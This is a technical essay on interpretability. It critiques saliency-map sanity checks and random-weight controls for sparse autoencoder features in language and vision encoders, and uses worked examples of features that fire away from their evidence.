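where w_i is a filter and v_ik is the weight that connects its output at this patch to the class score. The condition w_i · y > 0 means that the filter fired, which happens only if it points partly in the direction of the patch. The filters are otherwise random, so over many of them the other components cancel and the average points along y. In the plain gradient, v_ik is negative as often as positive, and the sum is noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative terms, which leaves a sum that resembles the patch. The same holds for every patch and every class, so the map approximates the image itself.

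The copy is good because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that a close match needs only about a thousand filters if each covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better copy than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

Training changes the copy of the image that Guided Backpropagation produces, but doesn't make it an explanation of the class. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, patches that the trained filters don't respond to disappear from the map. The early layers mainly remove patches without edges, so the map looks like a line drawing. Nie and colleagues found that the map was almost the same whether the final, fully connected layers were trained or random. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur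 hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in methods that pass a relevance score back through the network. One rule for doing this divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. A common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses this rule, as does Excitation Backprop, the method whose paper introduced the pointing game. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any vector gives a multiple of c. The choice of class changes only the vector being multiplied, so it can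 rescale the map but can't change which parts stand out.

A small example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that every layer has two units and multiplies the relevance by the same matrix

[0.8 0.3]
[0.2 0.7]

If all the relevance starts on the first unit, (1, 0), it becomes (0.8, 0.2) after one layer and (0.602, 0.398) after eight. If it all starts on the second unit, (0, 1), it becomes (0.3, 0.7) after one layer and (0.598, 0.402) after eight. After eight layers, the two opposite starting points give nearly the same map.

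The effect was just as clear in real networks. On a picture containing both a cat and a dog, the LRP variant gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Of the methods with modified rules that Sixt and colleagues put through the weight test, only DeepLIFT passed, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM avoid the problem because they use the true gradient. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because photographs in the standard datasets usually have a single labelled object, so people had little occasion to compare the maps for two classes.

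### Problems with the tests

A map can also stay the same after randomization for reasons unrelated to the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that MNIST images contain only a digit. A random network may preserve enough of the image for a map to highlight the digit, and a correct map of the trained network should highlight it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were fully sensitive to the weights.

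They treat the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. To isolate the effect of the weights on the map S of an image x, they average over tasks t that the image could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here M_t is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The 2018 test used only standard tasks, in which the object is usually alone or central. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a trained network should use other parts of the image. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. A third task placed two photographs together, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only the espresso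 determined the label.

Guided Backpropagation passed in each case. Its maps highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other, and they highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. A random network's map covered both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye and gave no similarity scores, but the differences are large enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. The differences are consistent with the theory, in which the trained filters determine which patches reach the map. A network trained to ignore baboons may filter them out early. The maps could then differ between two networks and still fail to distinguish two classes within one network.

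In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) also found that the result depended more on the model than on the saliency method. They rated the maps of four methods on three detectors. On EfficientDet-D0, all four got the same high rating. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, is the same as the ordinary gradient on this network because the network has no ReLUs. (Standard vision transformers don't use ReLUs either.) On Faster R-CNN, Guided Backpropagation got the lowest rating. Random weights produced a checkerboard pattern there, which kept SSIM high even though the pattern had shifted across the image. The exact scores mean little because the study used only 15 images and ratings by eye, but the checkerboard is a clear example of an artifact inflating a similarity measure.

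Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most thorough criticism of these tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped invent LRP, which does badly in the tests, but their arguments don't depend on that. They first point out that randomization tests contradict tests that blur the highest-scoring regions and measure how far the prediction falls. Guided Backpropagation and LRP score worse than the plain gradient under randomization but better under blurring.

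One cause is the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated noise. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise as well.

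The other cause is that randomizing from the top down preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them are, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization. Skip connections also preserve behaviour, because they carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have remained similar.

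Strong activations tend to stay important under random weights too. Suppose that one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size. If the strong group contributes positively to a unit in a random layer above, then by their formula the weak group's contribution exceeds the strong group's only about 3% of the time. They conclude that randomization can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank methods that pass.

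This criticism matters for feature heatmaps. Randomizing layer 12 of a 12-layer encoder doesn't change an activation map from layer 11, and it shouldn't, because the map doesn't depend on layer 12. Vision transformers also have a skip connection around every attention layer, so randomizing a few layers may leave much of a token's content intact.

### Repairs and recent use

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes to the randomization test. The first averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomizes the layers from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse with their noise averaged out, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so by this measure noise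 accounts for a small part of the differences.

Their other repair doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network and measures the relative increase in the map's entropy:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. A score above zero counts as good, on the assumption that a random network should give a less orderly map. An edge detector scores zero because its map doesn't change, and pure noise scores about zero because it is equally disorderly before and after randomization. This fixes the problem with SSIM, but the histogram doesn't record where values appear in the map. If randomization moved a highlight from a bird's head to an equally large piece of sky, the score would still be zero.

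Researchers still use the original test, sometimes in ways they should have abandoned after the criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and cites the known shortcomings, but still describes the version of its method with the lowest similarity as performing best. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) follows better practice by randomizing every parameter, so no lower layers stay intact. Its maps look like the output of an edge detector, so the check was needed. Over 100 ImageNet images, the correlation between trained and random maps was 0.28, and the IoU of the selected regions was 0.04. The maps clearly depend on the weights, although a correlation of 0.28 suggests that some of the image's structure survives. The IoU could be low simply because the random network's map rarely exceeds the threshold, so it is less decisive than it looks.

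Most of the evidence so far concerns convolutional networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading test to HiT, a transformer designed so that its classifications can be explained patch by patch. The maps changed a great deal, which shows that they depend on the weights. It doesn't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tested a transformer that receives its input from a convolutional network. Randomizing both parts made the maps meaningless. Randomizing only the transformer made them noisy, but they still highlighted some relevant objects, much as Binder and colleagues' argument about intact lower layers would predict.

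### What passing and failing mean

Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as a search for invariances, meaning changes to the model or data that don't alter the map. An invariance rules a method out for any task that depends on what was changed. A hospital that wants to know whether its bone-age network relies on the right parts of an X-ray can't use a map that looks the same when the weights are random. The same invariance may be harmless in other tasks. Sixt and colleagues suggest that a map that doesn't depend on the later layers may be good enough for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, since local, low-level features already predict the disease. In both cases, the test result is valid only if the randomization changed what the network responds to.

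Passing supports a much weaker conclusion. A program could add up all of a network's weights, use the total to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise as a heatmap. The map would be reproducible, depend on every weight and pass any of the similarity tests, but it would contain no information about the image or the answer. Researchers do design methods with the tests in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient-times-input so that the outline of the digit disappears for a network trained on random labels. This fixes a known defect but doesn't establish that the remaining scores are right.

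Attribution maps of sparse features often come from the same methods, so they can inherit all of these failures. Gradient-times-input will make the photograph visible in the map of any feature. A rule that passes back only positive relevance may give nearly the same map for "blue feathers" as for "branches". A quick check is to compare the maps of two unrelated features on the same photograph, as Sixt and colleagues did with the correct class and a random one.

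Activation maps need no backward pass, so they don't inherit these mechanisms. But a random network's activations also preserve much of an image's structure, so an activation map could show a clean outline even if training contributed little to it. Ruling this out requires random-weight controls for both the encoder and the SAE.

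## Random-weight controls for sparse features

An activation map passes the 2018 randomization test almost automatically, because randomizing the model's weights changes the patch tokens that the SAE receives. If the SAE stays fixed, those tokens are also unlike anything in its training data, so its features fire in arbitrary places or not at all. The test can therefore catch software errors but little else.

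A random-weight control can also expose a misleading display. Lim and colleagues multiply the photograph by the activations, so the photograph's edges appear wherever a feature is active, whatever the weights are. Gradient-times-input has the same flaw. Comparing the raw activations avoids it.

A harder test is to randomize the encoder, train a new SAE on the tokens it produces, and check whether the new features' heatmaps look as meaningful as the original features' heatmaps. If they do, a clean heatmap isn't evidence that the encoder learned anything.

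### Clean maps without learning

There are good reasons to expect some clean maps from an untrained encoder. Its first step is to multiply the pixels of each patch by a random matrix W. Two patches of the same lawn have similar pixels, so they get similar tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a more general argument for language models that applies equally well to patches. Suppose that each input x mixes a few patterns from a large set:

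x = Dz + e

The columns of D are the patterns, z has few non-zero entries, and e is noise. The random matrix turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + We

The patterns now point in new directions, but z hasn't changed. If one SAE could recover z from the pixels, another could in principle recover the same z from the random tokens, and the two would produce the same heatmaps.

The deeper layers of an untrained vision transformer may do little to disturb this. With typical starting weights, queries and keys match only weakly, so attention gives every token nearly the same average of the other tokens. This shifts all of an image's tokens by about the same amount, and the skip connections preserve each token's own content. A map from layer 11 could therefore still follow the edge of the lawn.

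Even an SAE feature with random weights tends to produce connected regions. Such a feature might measure how far each token vector extends in a random direction and fire above some threshold. For two token vectors of equal length, the correlation between their responses over many random directions equals their cosine similarity. If the threshold lets the feature fire 1% of the time and two neighbouring tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a feature that fires on one will also fire on the other a little over half of the time. If the two tokens are unrelated and their vectors are at right angles, it will fire on the second only 1% of the time. The untrained feature will therefore tend to fire across whole patches of lawn or sky.

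### What each control isolates

| Control | What a good score under the control would mean |
|---|---|
| Randomize the encoder and keep the SAE | The map or its display hardly depends on the encoder |
| Randomize the encoder and retrain the SAE | The images and the architecture are enough to produce the score |
| Freeze part of the SAE at random values and train the rest | The score doesn't require that part to be learned |
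| Shuffle feature identities | The score doesn't depend on which feature is which |
| Shuffle patch positions | The score doesn't depend on where the feature fires |

Researchers can shuffle feature identities by keeping each map but pairing it with another feature's description. The new scores show how well wrong descriptions score. Researchers can also shuffle identities inside the SAE, so that each activation is multiplied by another feature's decoder direction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did this in three language models, with one fixed permutation for each. The number and size of the active entries stayed the same, but replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's loss far more than it did without the shuffle. They note that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to the shuffle.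 This shuffle also leaves a feature's heatmap unchanged, because the SAE computes its activations before the decoder uses them.

Scores such as IoU depend on the positions of the active patches. If a feature is active on 10 of 196 patches and a mask covers 20, placing the active patches at random would put about one inside the mask, for an IoU of 1/29, or about 0.03. This baseline is too easy to beat, since real maps form connected regions and objects tend to be near the centre. A fairer baseline is the map's IoU with the mask from another photograph of the same kind of object.

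Rearranging the photograph's patches before the encoder processes them tests instead whether a feature depends on their arrangement. If each activation simply moves with its patch, the feature responds to local colour or texture. If a "wing" feature weakens when the wing is in pieces, it also depends on the surrounding patches.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Most of the evidence on these controls comes from language models. Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose developers also published the weights from before training. They trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

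- the trained model;
- the same model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of the learned weights;
- a version that redraws everything except the learned word vectors;
- the model at its starting weights;
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector in place of each word.

For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description from examples that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a set of texts were ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. The metric therefore detects consistent structure in the input, but not whether the model has learned anything from it.

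The overlap wasn't universal, since randomized versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from one with random weights.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from randomized ones. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across different words. A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of three bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In randomized models it generally stayed lower, because many features responded to only one or a few words. Such features are easy to describe, which helps to explain their good scores.

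They couldn't determine why untrained models produce such features. Language may already have the sparse structure and random weights may preserve it, as in the argument above. Random networks may also add some of it. In a toy experiment, an SAE compressed the outputs of a small random network almost as well when the inputs were plain noise as when they were sparse mixtures.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, with metrics that use human labels. In sparse probing, a simple classifier must recognise a labelled category, such as a profession or a programming language, from one or a few features. Another test starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses. The tester removes the features most related to gender and checks whether the classifier becomes better at telling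 professors from nurses in a balanced set. On both tests, SAEs from the trained model did much better than SAEs from the untrained model, which were about as good as the model's raw activations, or worse. On autointerpretability, SAEs from the trained model did only slightly better.

Part of this gap comes from the models themselves. A classifier with access to all the activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, so even a perfect dictionary would have had less information to recover from the untrained model. A useful metric should fall when the model has learned less, so this isn't a defect in the control. But SAEs from the untrained model scored higher on one test, which removes the features for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category loses accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this comparison may be misleading, because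 the classifiers on the untrained model were less accurate to begin with.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a clear difference, using the raw dimensions of three language models instead of an SAE. With random weights, its unsupervised search found no features in two of the models and one in the third, a group of five dimensions that responded to unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". This is compatible with Heap and colleagues' results, because an SAE can learn directions that a search over raw dimensions may miss. It suggests that the SAE contributes to the readable features of untrained models.

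### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained model intact and randomized the SAE instead. They mainly used layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one baseline, the decoder directions are random and fixed. In a second, "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. In a third, the encoder directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

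The abstract reports that the baselines matched trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. The results for one type of SAE show how the last two pairs came about:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
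|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on both probing and editing. The abstract's scores of 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, the frozen decoder and the soft-frozen decoder. Across all layers and models tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs each. Many of these results are close, but it is too strong to say that the baselines matched the trained SAE.

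The soft-frozen directions are also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where training can choose any u at right angles to r. The direction can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature of the model, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But this learned part doesn't fully explain the results. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces the learned part to about 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

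The frozen encoder is the most important baseline for heatmaps because the SAE's encoder determines where a feature fires. If only the decoder is frozen, the heatmaps still come from learned detectors. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The trained SAE did much better, averaging 0.90, but the frozen encoder still yields enough high-scoring features to fill a figure with convincing examples.

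Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had published for four CLIP layers with SAEs of the same design but entirely random weights. For rarely active features, they showed images from different activation levels. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison is only suggestive because it has no scores or heatmaps. However, Klotz and colleagues also found that existing metrics didn't reliably separate trained from untrained vision SAEs.

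By contrast, a stricter test on vision encoders separated trained SAEs from SAEs with random decoders. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP, an image encoder trained with text. There were three settings, each with five SAEs trained from different random starting points. Li paired each feature with the closest direction in another SAE, removed each of the two in turn, and compared the effects on the encoder's output. The effects agreed closely for 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs in the three settings. When the second SAE had a random decoder, they agreed for none of 3,200 pairs in any setting.

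That zero was almost inevitable. At the layer where Li removes the features, the mismatch between two features is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ is the similarity of their activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their strengths. Even with the best possible r, the mismatch is 1 − (cρ)², so getting it down to Li's limit of 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature usually has a cosine of about 0.14. The control confirms that a random dictionary doesn't contain the trained features, but it doesn't show whether the random dictionary's own features look meaningful.

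Two of Li's other results matter more for heatmaps. When Li kept the decoder directions but shuffled the encoder's detectors among the features, none of 640 pairs agreed, so features can share a direction but fire on different parts of an image. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 88% of the matched features from separately trained SAEs failed the test. An auditor who finds a striking feature there should retrain the SAE from another starting point and check whether the feature reappears.

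### Whether the fault lies in the features or the metrics

Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and both say that trained SAEs may still find real features. This is the right reading, because if a trained and an untrained model get the same average score, the score doesn't establish that the features were learned, though some of them may have been. Heap et al. add that an SAE may describe an untrained model correctly, since preserving the structure of the input is itself a simple computation. For example, a feature that fires on grass in an untrained encoder does track grass, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training taught the encoder about grass.

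A large dictionary also helps random features. Sparse probing picks the best feature out of tens of thousands, and some random directions will happen to point towards the examples of a concept. Their correlation with the concept holds on new examples, but it is weak evidence that the model treats the concept as a unit.

The synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is stronger evidence against the features themselves, because the true directions are known. They generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input,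 recovered 43%.

When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other types recovered 3 out of 3,200. The task was therefore solvable, but good reconstruction did not guarantee solving it. It is less certain how far this applies to real models. The synthetic directions were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real data, and the number active at once was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with 7% for the main Gemma SAEs. TopK also had no similar advantage on Gemma. The result is a reason to distrust features for rare concepts in particular, since even a dictionary that reconstructs tokens well may lack them.

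### The missing experiment on vision encoders

No published study appears to have retrained an SAE on an untrained vision encoder and compared its heatmaps with those from a trained encoder. The language results are a poor substitute because the inputs differ. The same word always enters a language model as the same vector, so single-word features are easy to find even with random weights. Image patches rarely repeat exactly, which should make such features harder to find. But neighbouring patches are often similar, which makes it easier for a random feature to produce a tidy region in a heatmap.

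The experiment would need three versions of DINOv2 and CLIP: the trained encoder, one with every weight redrawn at its original scale, and one that keeps only the learned patch projection. Researchers would train new SAEs of the same size on each version, from several starting points, and compare them at the same number of active features, since denser maps cover more of an image. Another SAE trained directly on the patches' pixels would show how well an SAE can do without an encoder. The researchers would then score a random sample of features, rather than selected good ones, against masks on new images with thresholds fixed in advance, and should report colours, materials, parts and whole objects separately.

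The gap between trained and untrained encoders will probably be small for colours and materials, because patches of the same material often have similar pixels. Materials also had the highest overlap in the LLaVA study by Zhang and colleagues, so part of that overlap may not depend on learning. Parts and objects should show a larger gap. Beaks, for example, differ in colour, shape and background, and random weights cannot group their tokens. The gap should also widen in later layers, just as the entropy of features increased in later layers of trained language models.

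Heatmaps from an untrained encoder may even follow the edges of regions more closely than CLIP's do. Kravets and colleagues found that CLIP's object features usually peaked outside the object. In an untrained encoder, each token should mostly keep the content of its own patch. If the untrained encoder's heatmaps do follow edges more closely, a sharp outline would be poor evidence of what an encoder has learned.

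If trained encoders score higher than random-weight ones only on parts and objects, a clean map is evidence of learning for a beak but not for a lawn. If the two score the same in every category, overlap with a mask can't be evidence of learning at all. If trained encoders score higher even on colours and materials, the warning from work on language models mostly doesn't apply to these maps. Until someone runs the full comparison, an auditor can run a small version for a single feature by training an SAE on the pixels of the patches and looking for a feature that fires in the same places across a set of new images. If there is one, the photographs alone could have produced the heatmap.

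## Whether a feature fires where its evidence lies

An activation map can mislead about what made a feature active even if it matches a mask on new images and disappears when the weights are randomized, as a small calculation shows.

### A feature with its evidence in another patch

In a simple example, an image has four patches. Only patch 1 holds the relevant content, so it has the value 1 and the others have the value 0. One attention layer mixes the patches, with fixed attention weights and no skip connection to keep the arithmetic simple. The feature is ReLU(h − 0.3), where h is a token's value after attention.

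| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the patch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight that this token gives to patch 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Activation at this token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Activation at token 4 after blanking this patch | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The activation map is (0, 0, 0, 0.6), so only patch 4 is bright. Blanking patch 4 changes nothing because it was already empty, but blanking patch 1, where the map is dark, stops the feature from firing. The map correctly shows where the feature fires, but a label based on the contents of patch 4 would describe an empty patch rather than the evidence in patch 1.

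In a real encoder, a skip connection carries patch 4's own content into token 4, which ties the token to its position. Attention weights also depend on the image. Patch 4 helps to set token 4's query, so repainting that patch could redirect the attention and switch the feature off, even if the patch held none of the relevant content. Whether a feature fires where its evidence lies therefore has to be tested for each feature, and at least two research groups have found features that don't.

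### Peaks on an empty floor

Han and colleagues looked for such features in ViT-L/14, a CLIP encoder with 24 layers. They trained an SAE on each layer, using 500 million image patches from ImageNet. For a given feature and image, they took the token with the highest activation and scored every input patch by its contribution to that activation. They call this attribution map the feature's effective receptive field.

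Their main method was AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with rules for attention layers. They ran it back from the feature's activation through the SAE's encoder and the transformer. They compared it with integrated gradients, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, which estimates a patch's average effect across many combinations of visible and hidden patches.

Their clearest example is a feature they call "Despair", which they report fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. In one picture it peaks on bare floor in the background, while the attribution map highlights the pills. *D-Scope* crops the patch around the strongest token in each image, so it would have presented a piece of floor as the visual evidence for this feature. Another feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

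Han and colleagues also ran insertion tests, in which they added patches to a blank image in order of estimated importance and recorded how quickly the activation recovered. In the four-patch example, ranking by activation would insert patch 4 first, recovering nothing, while ranking by attribution would insert patch 1 first, recovering the full 0.6. In CLIP, attribution beat activation by a wide margin across layers, and AttnLRP did best. Attribution did modestly better even for features that fire on their own evidence. Insertion tests have their own problems, since a few patches on a blank canvas don't look like a photograph, but attribution's advantage would be hard to explain if features generally fired where their evidence lay.

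It is less clear how common the mismatch is. Han and colleagues reviewed the first 100 features of each layer by hand and flagged those whose strongest patches didn't fit the attribution map. They found few before layer 9, all of them features of the class token. The flagged share rose steeply in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22, with concepts such as "three" and "knight in armour".

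I would treat the 14% as a rough figure.

Han and colleagues call the manual judging subjective. Even with perfect judging, 14 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 22%. The first 100 features also may not be typical. The SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, and in the common version of that design the first features form the smallest of several nested dictionaries and tend to be the most general. The count also depends on AttnLRP being right, since a faulty attribution map would make an ordinary feature look misplaced.

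The group called its 2025 method CaFE, for "Causal Feature Explanation". The follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), expands CaFE as "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation" and describes the maps as showing "attributional evidence". The new wording is more careful, because a backward pass changes nothing in the image and can't establish a cause by itself. The causal evidence in the 2025 paper comes from the insertion tests.

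### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found a more extreme mismatch in DINOv2. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features, about eight of them active per token, and ranked the features by their importance to a linear classifier that reads DINOv2's output. They measured importance as a feature's average activation multiplied by the weight the classifier gives to the feature's direction. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three features was active across much of the picture but not on the animal.

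They call these "Elsewhere" features. Each stands for something like "there is a rabbit in this image, but not here". It stops firing when the animal is removed from the picture, so it isn't a background detector.

A very simple computation can produce this behaviour. Suppose the image still has contents (1, 0, 0, 0), and each token's activation is the average of all four patches, 0.25, minus the token's own content, passed through a ReLU. The activations are then (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so the feature is active on every patch except the one with the object. Without the object, all four activations are zero.

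To find the evidence, Fel and colleagues used RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the feature's activation each time. It scores each position by the average activation over the copies in which that position stayed visible. They used 8,000 forward passes for each explanation, and RISE consistently ranked the animal as the most important region.

Only the differences between scores matter in such a map. If RISE hides each patch half of the time in the first four-patch example, patch 1 scores 0.6 and each of the others scores 0.3, because patch 1 is visible in half of the copies that show them. Patches that contribute nothing would therefore appear half as bright as patch 1 unless the software subtracts 0.3 from every score.

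Fel and colleagues warn against inferring that the classifier recognises rabbits by their surroundings just because a feature that matters greatly for "rabbit" is active over the grass and not over the rabbit. An auditor who saw only the activation map would naturally make that inference, and might then collect pictures of rabbits on new backgrounds to fix a shortcut that the model didn't have.

The classifier does use the background in one sense, because its input includes an average of the patch tokens alongside the class token. An Elsewhere feature therefore reaches it through the tokens over the grass. Removing the feature from those tokens should lower the rabbit score, while repainting the grass should mostly leave the score unchanged. The model can thus rely on the background tokens without relying on the background pixels, which are usually what an auditor looking for shortcuts means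 by "the background".

The same mechanism could produce the opposite error, which would be worse in an audit. If a feature peaked on the hull of a boat but drew its evidence from the water, its activation map would look reassuring and hide the shortcut.

The evidence for Elsewhere features consists mostly of examples. Fel and colleagues show a handful of photographs and describe the pattern as recurring across many classes, but they don't count the features or classes. The examples establish that such features exist, but they don't support the paper's larger claim that this is a fundamental strategy of vision transformers. Nor can an auditor use them to estimate how likely it is that a given background heatmap comes from an Elsewhere feature.

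### Tracing a feature back to pixels

The obvious remedy is to plot an attribution map next to the activation map, although such maps can inherit the failures of saliency maps. The four-patch example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose that token 4 gives its remaining weight of 0.1 to patch 4:

| Method, applied to the activation at token 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
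| Plain gradient | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a blank image | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods highlight patch 1. The plain gradient also highlights the empty patch 4, because adding content there would raise the activation. Gradient-times-input gives patch 1 a score larger than the activation it is meant to explain, and only the integrated gradients scores add up to that activation, 0.6.

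Unlike a class score, a sparse feature is zero at most tokens, and a ReLU passes no gradient back from zero. At token 1, h is only 0.1 below the threshold, yet all three methods return a blank map. They can't explain why a feature failed to fire, which an auditor often wants to know after a model has missed something. Attributing the value before the ReLU avoids this problem.

Another difficulty is that each token has its own attribution map, so a feature active on 50 patches has 50 maps. Han and colleagues use the map for the strongest token, but there are other ways to choose.

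Signs also matter more. In the Elsewhere example, the activation at token 2 rises by 0.25 for each unit of content in patch 1 and falls by 0.75 for each unit in patch 2. A gradient map without signs would be three times as bright on the empty patch as on the object. When Kim and colleagues need a single score per token, they use the overall magnitude of AttnLRP's many values for that token, which discards the signs. Their maps can then show that a patch mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the feature's activation.

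### Grad-FAM

Some features have no activation map at all. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained SAEs on a single vector for the whole image, either the pooled output of a ResNet-18 or the class token of a vision transformer. To connect these features to image regions, Flovik adapted Grad-CAM into a method called Grad-FAM. For a feature with activation φ and a chosen layer with channels F^k over P positions, it computes

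β_k = (1/P) Σ ∂φ/∂F^k_ij, summed over all positions

L_ij = |Σ_k β_k F^k_ij|

The map L is Grad-CAM's with φ in place of the class score and an absolute value in place of the step that discards negative results. Flovik's SAEs have no ReLU, so their features can be negative. The absolute value keeps strong influences in either direction but removes the sign that would tell them apart.

On the ResNet, Grad-FAM does less tracing than its name suggests. The pooled output is the average of each channel over all positions, and Flovik's encoder is linear, so φ = Σ_k e_k · mean(F^k) + c, where e_k are the feature's encoder weights. The derivative with respect to channel k is then e_k/P at every position. If the chosen layer is the last convolutional one, the map becomes

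L_ij = |Σ_k e_k F^k_ij| / P

Apart from the offset c and the scale, this is the SAE's encoder applied separately at each position, which makes it an activation map. It divides the feature's activation correctly among the positions of the last layer, but each position draws on a large part of the image, so the place where the feature fires can still differ from the place where its evidence lies.

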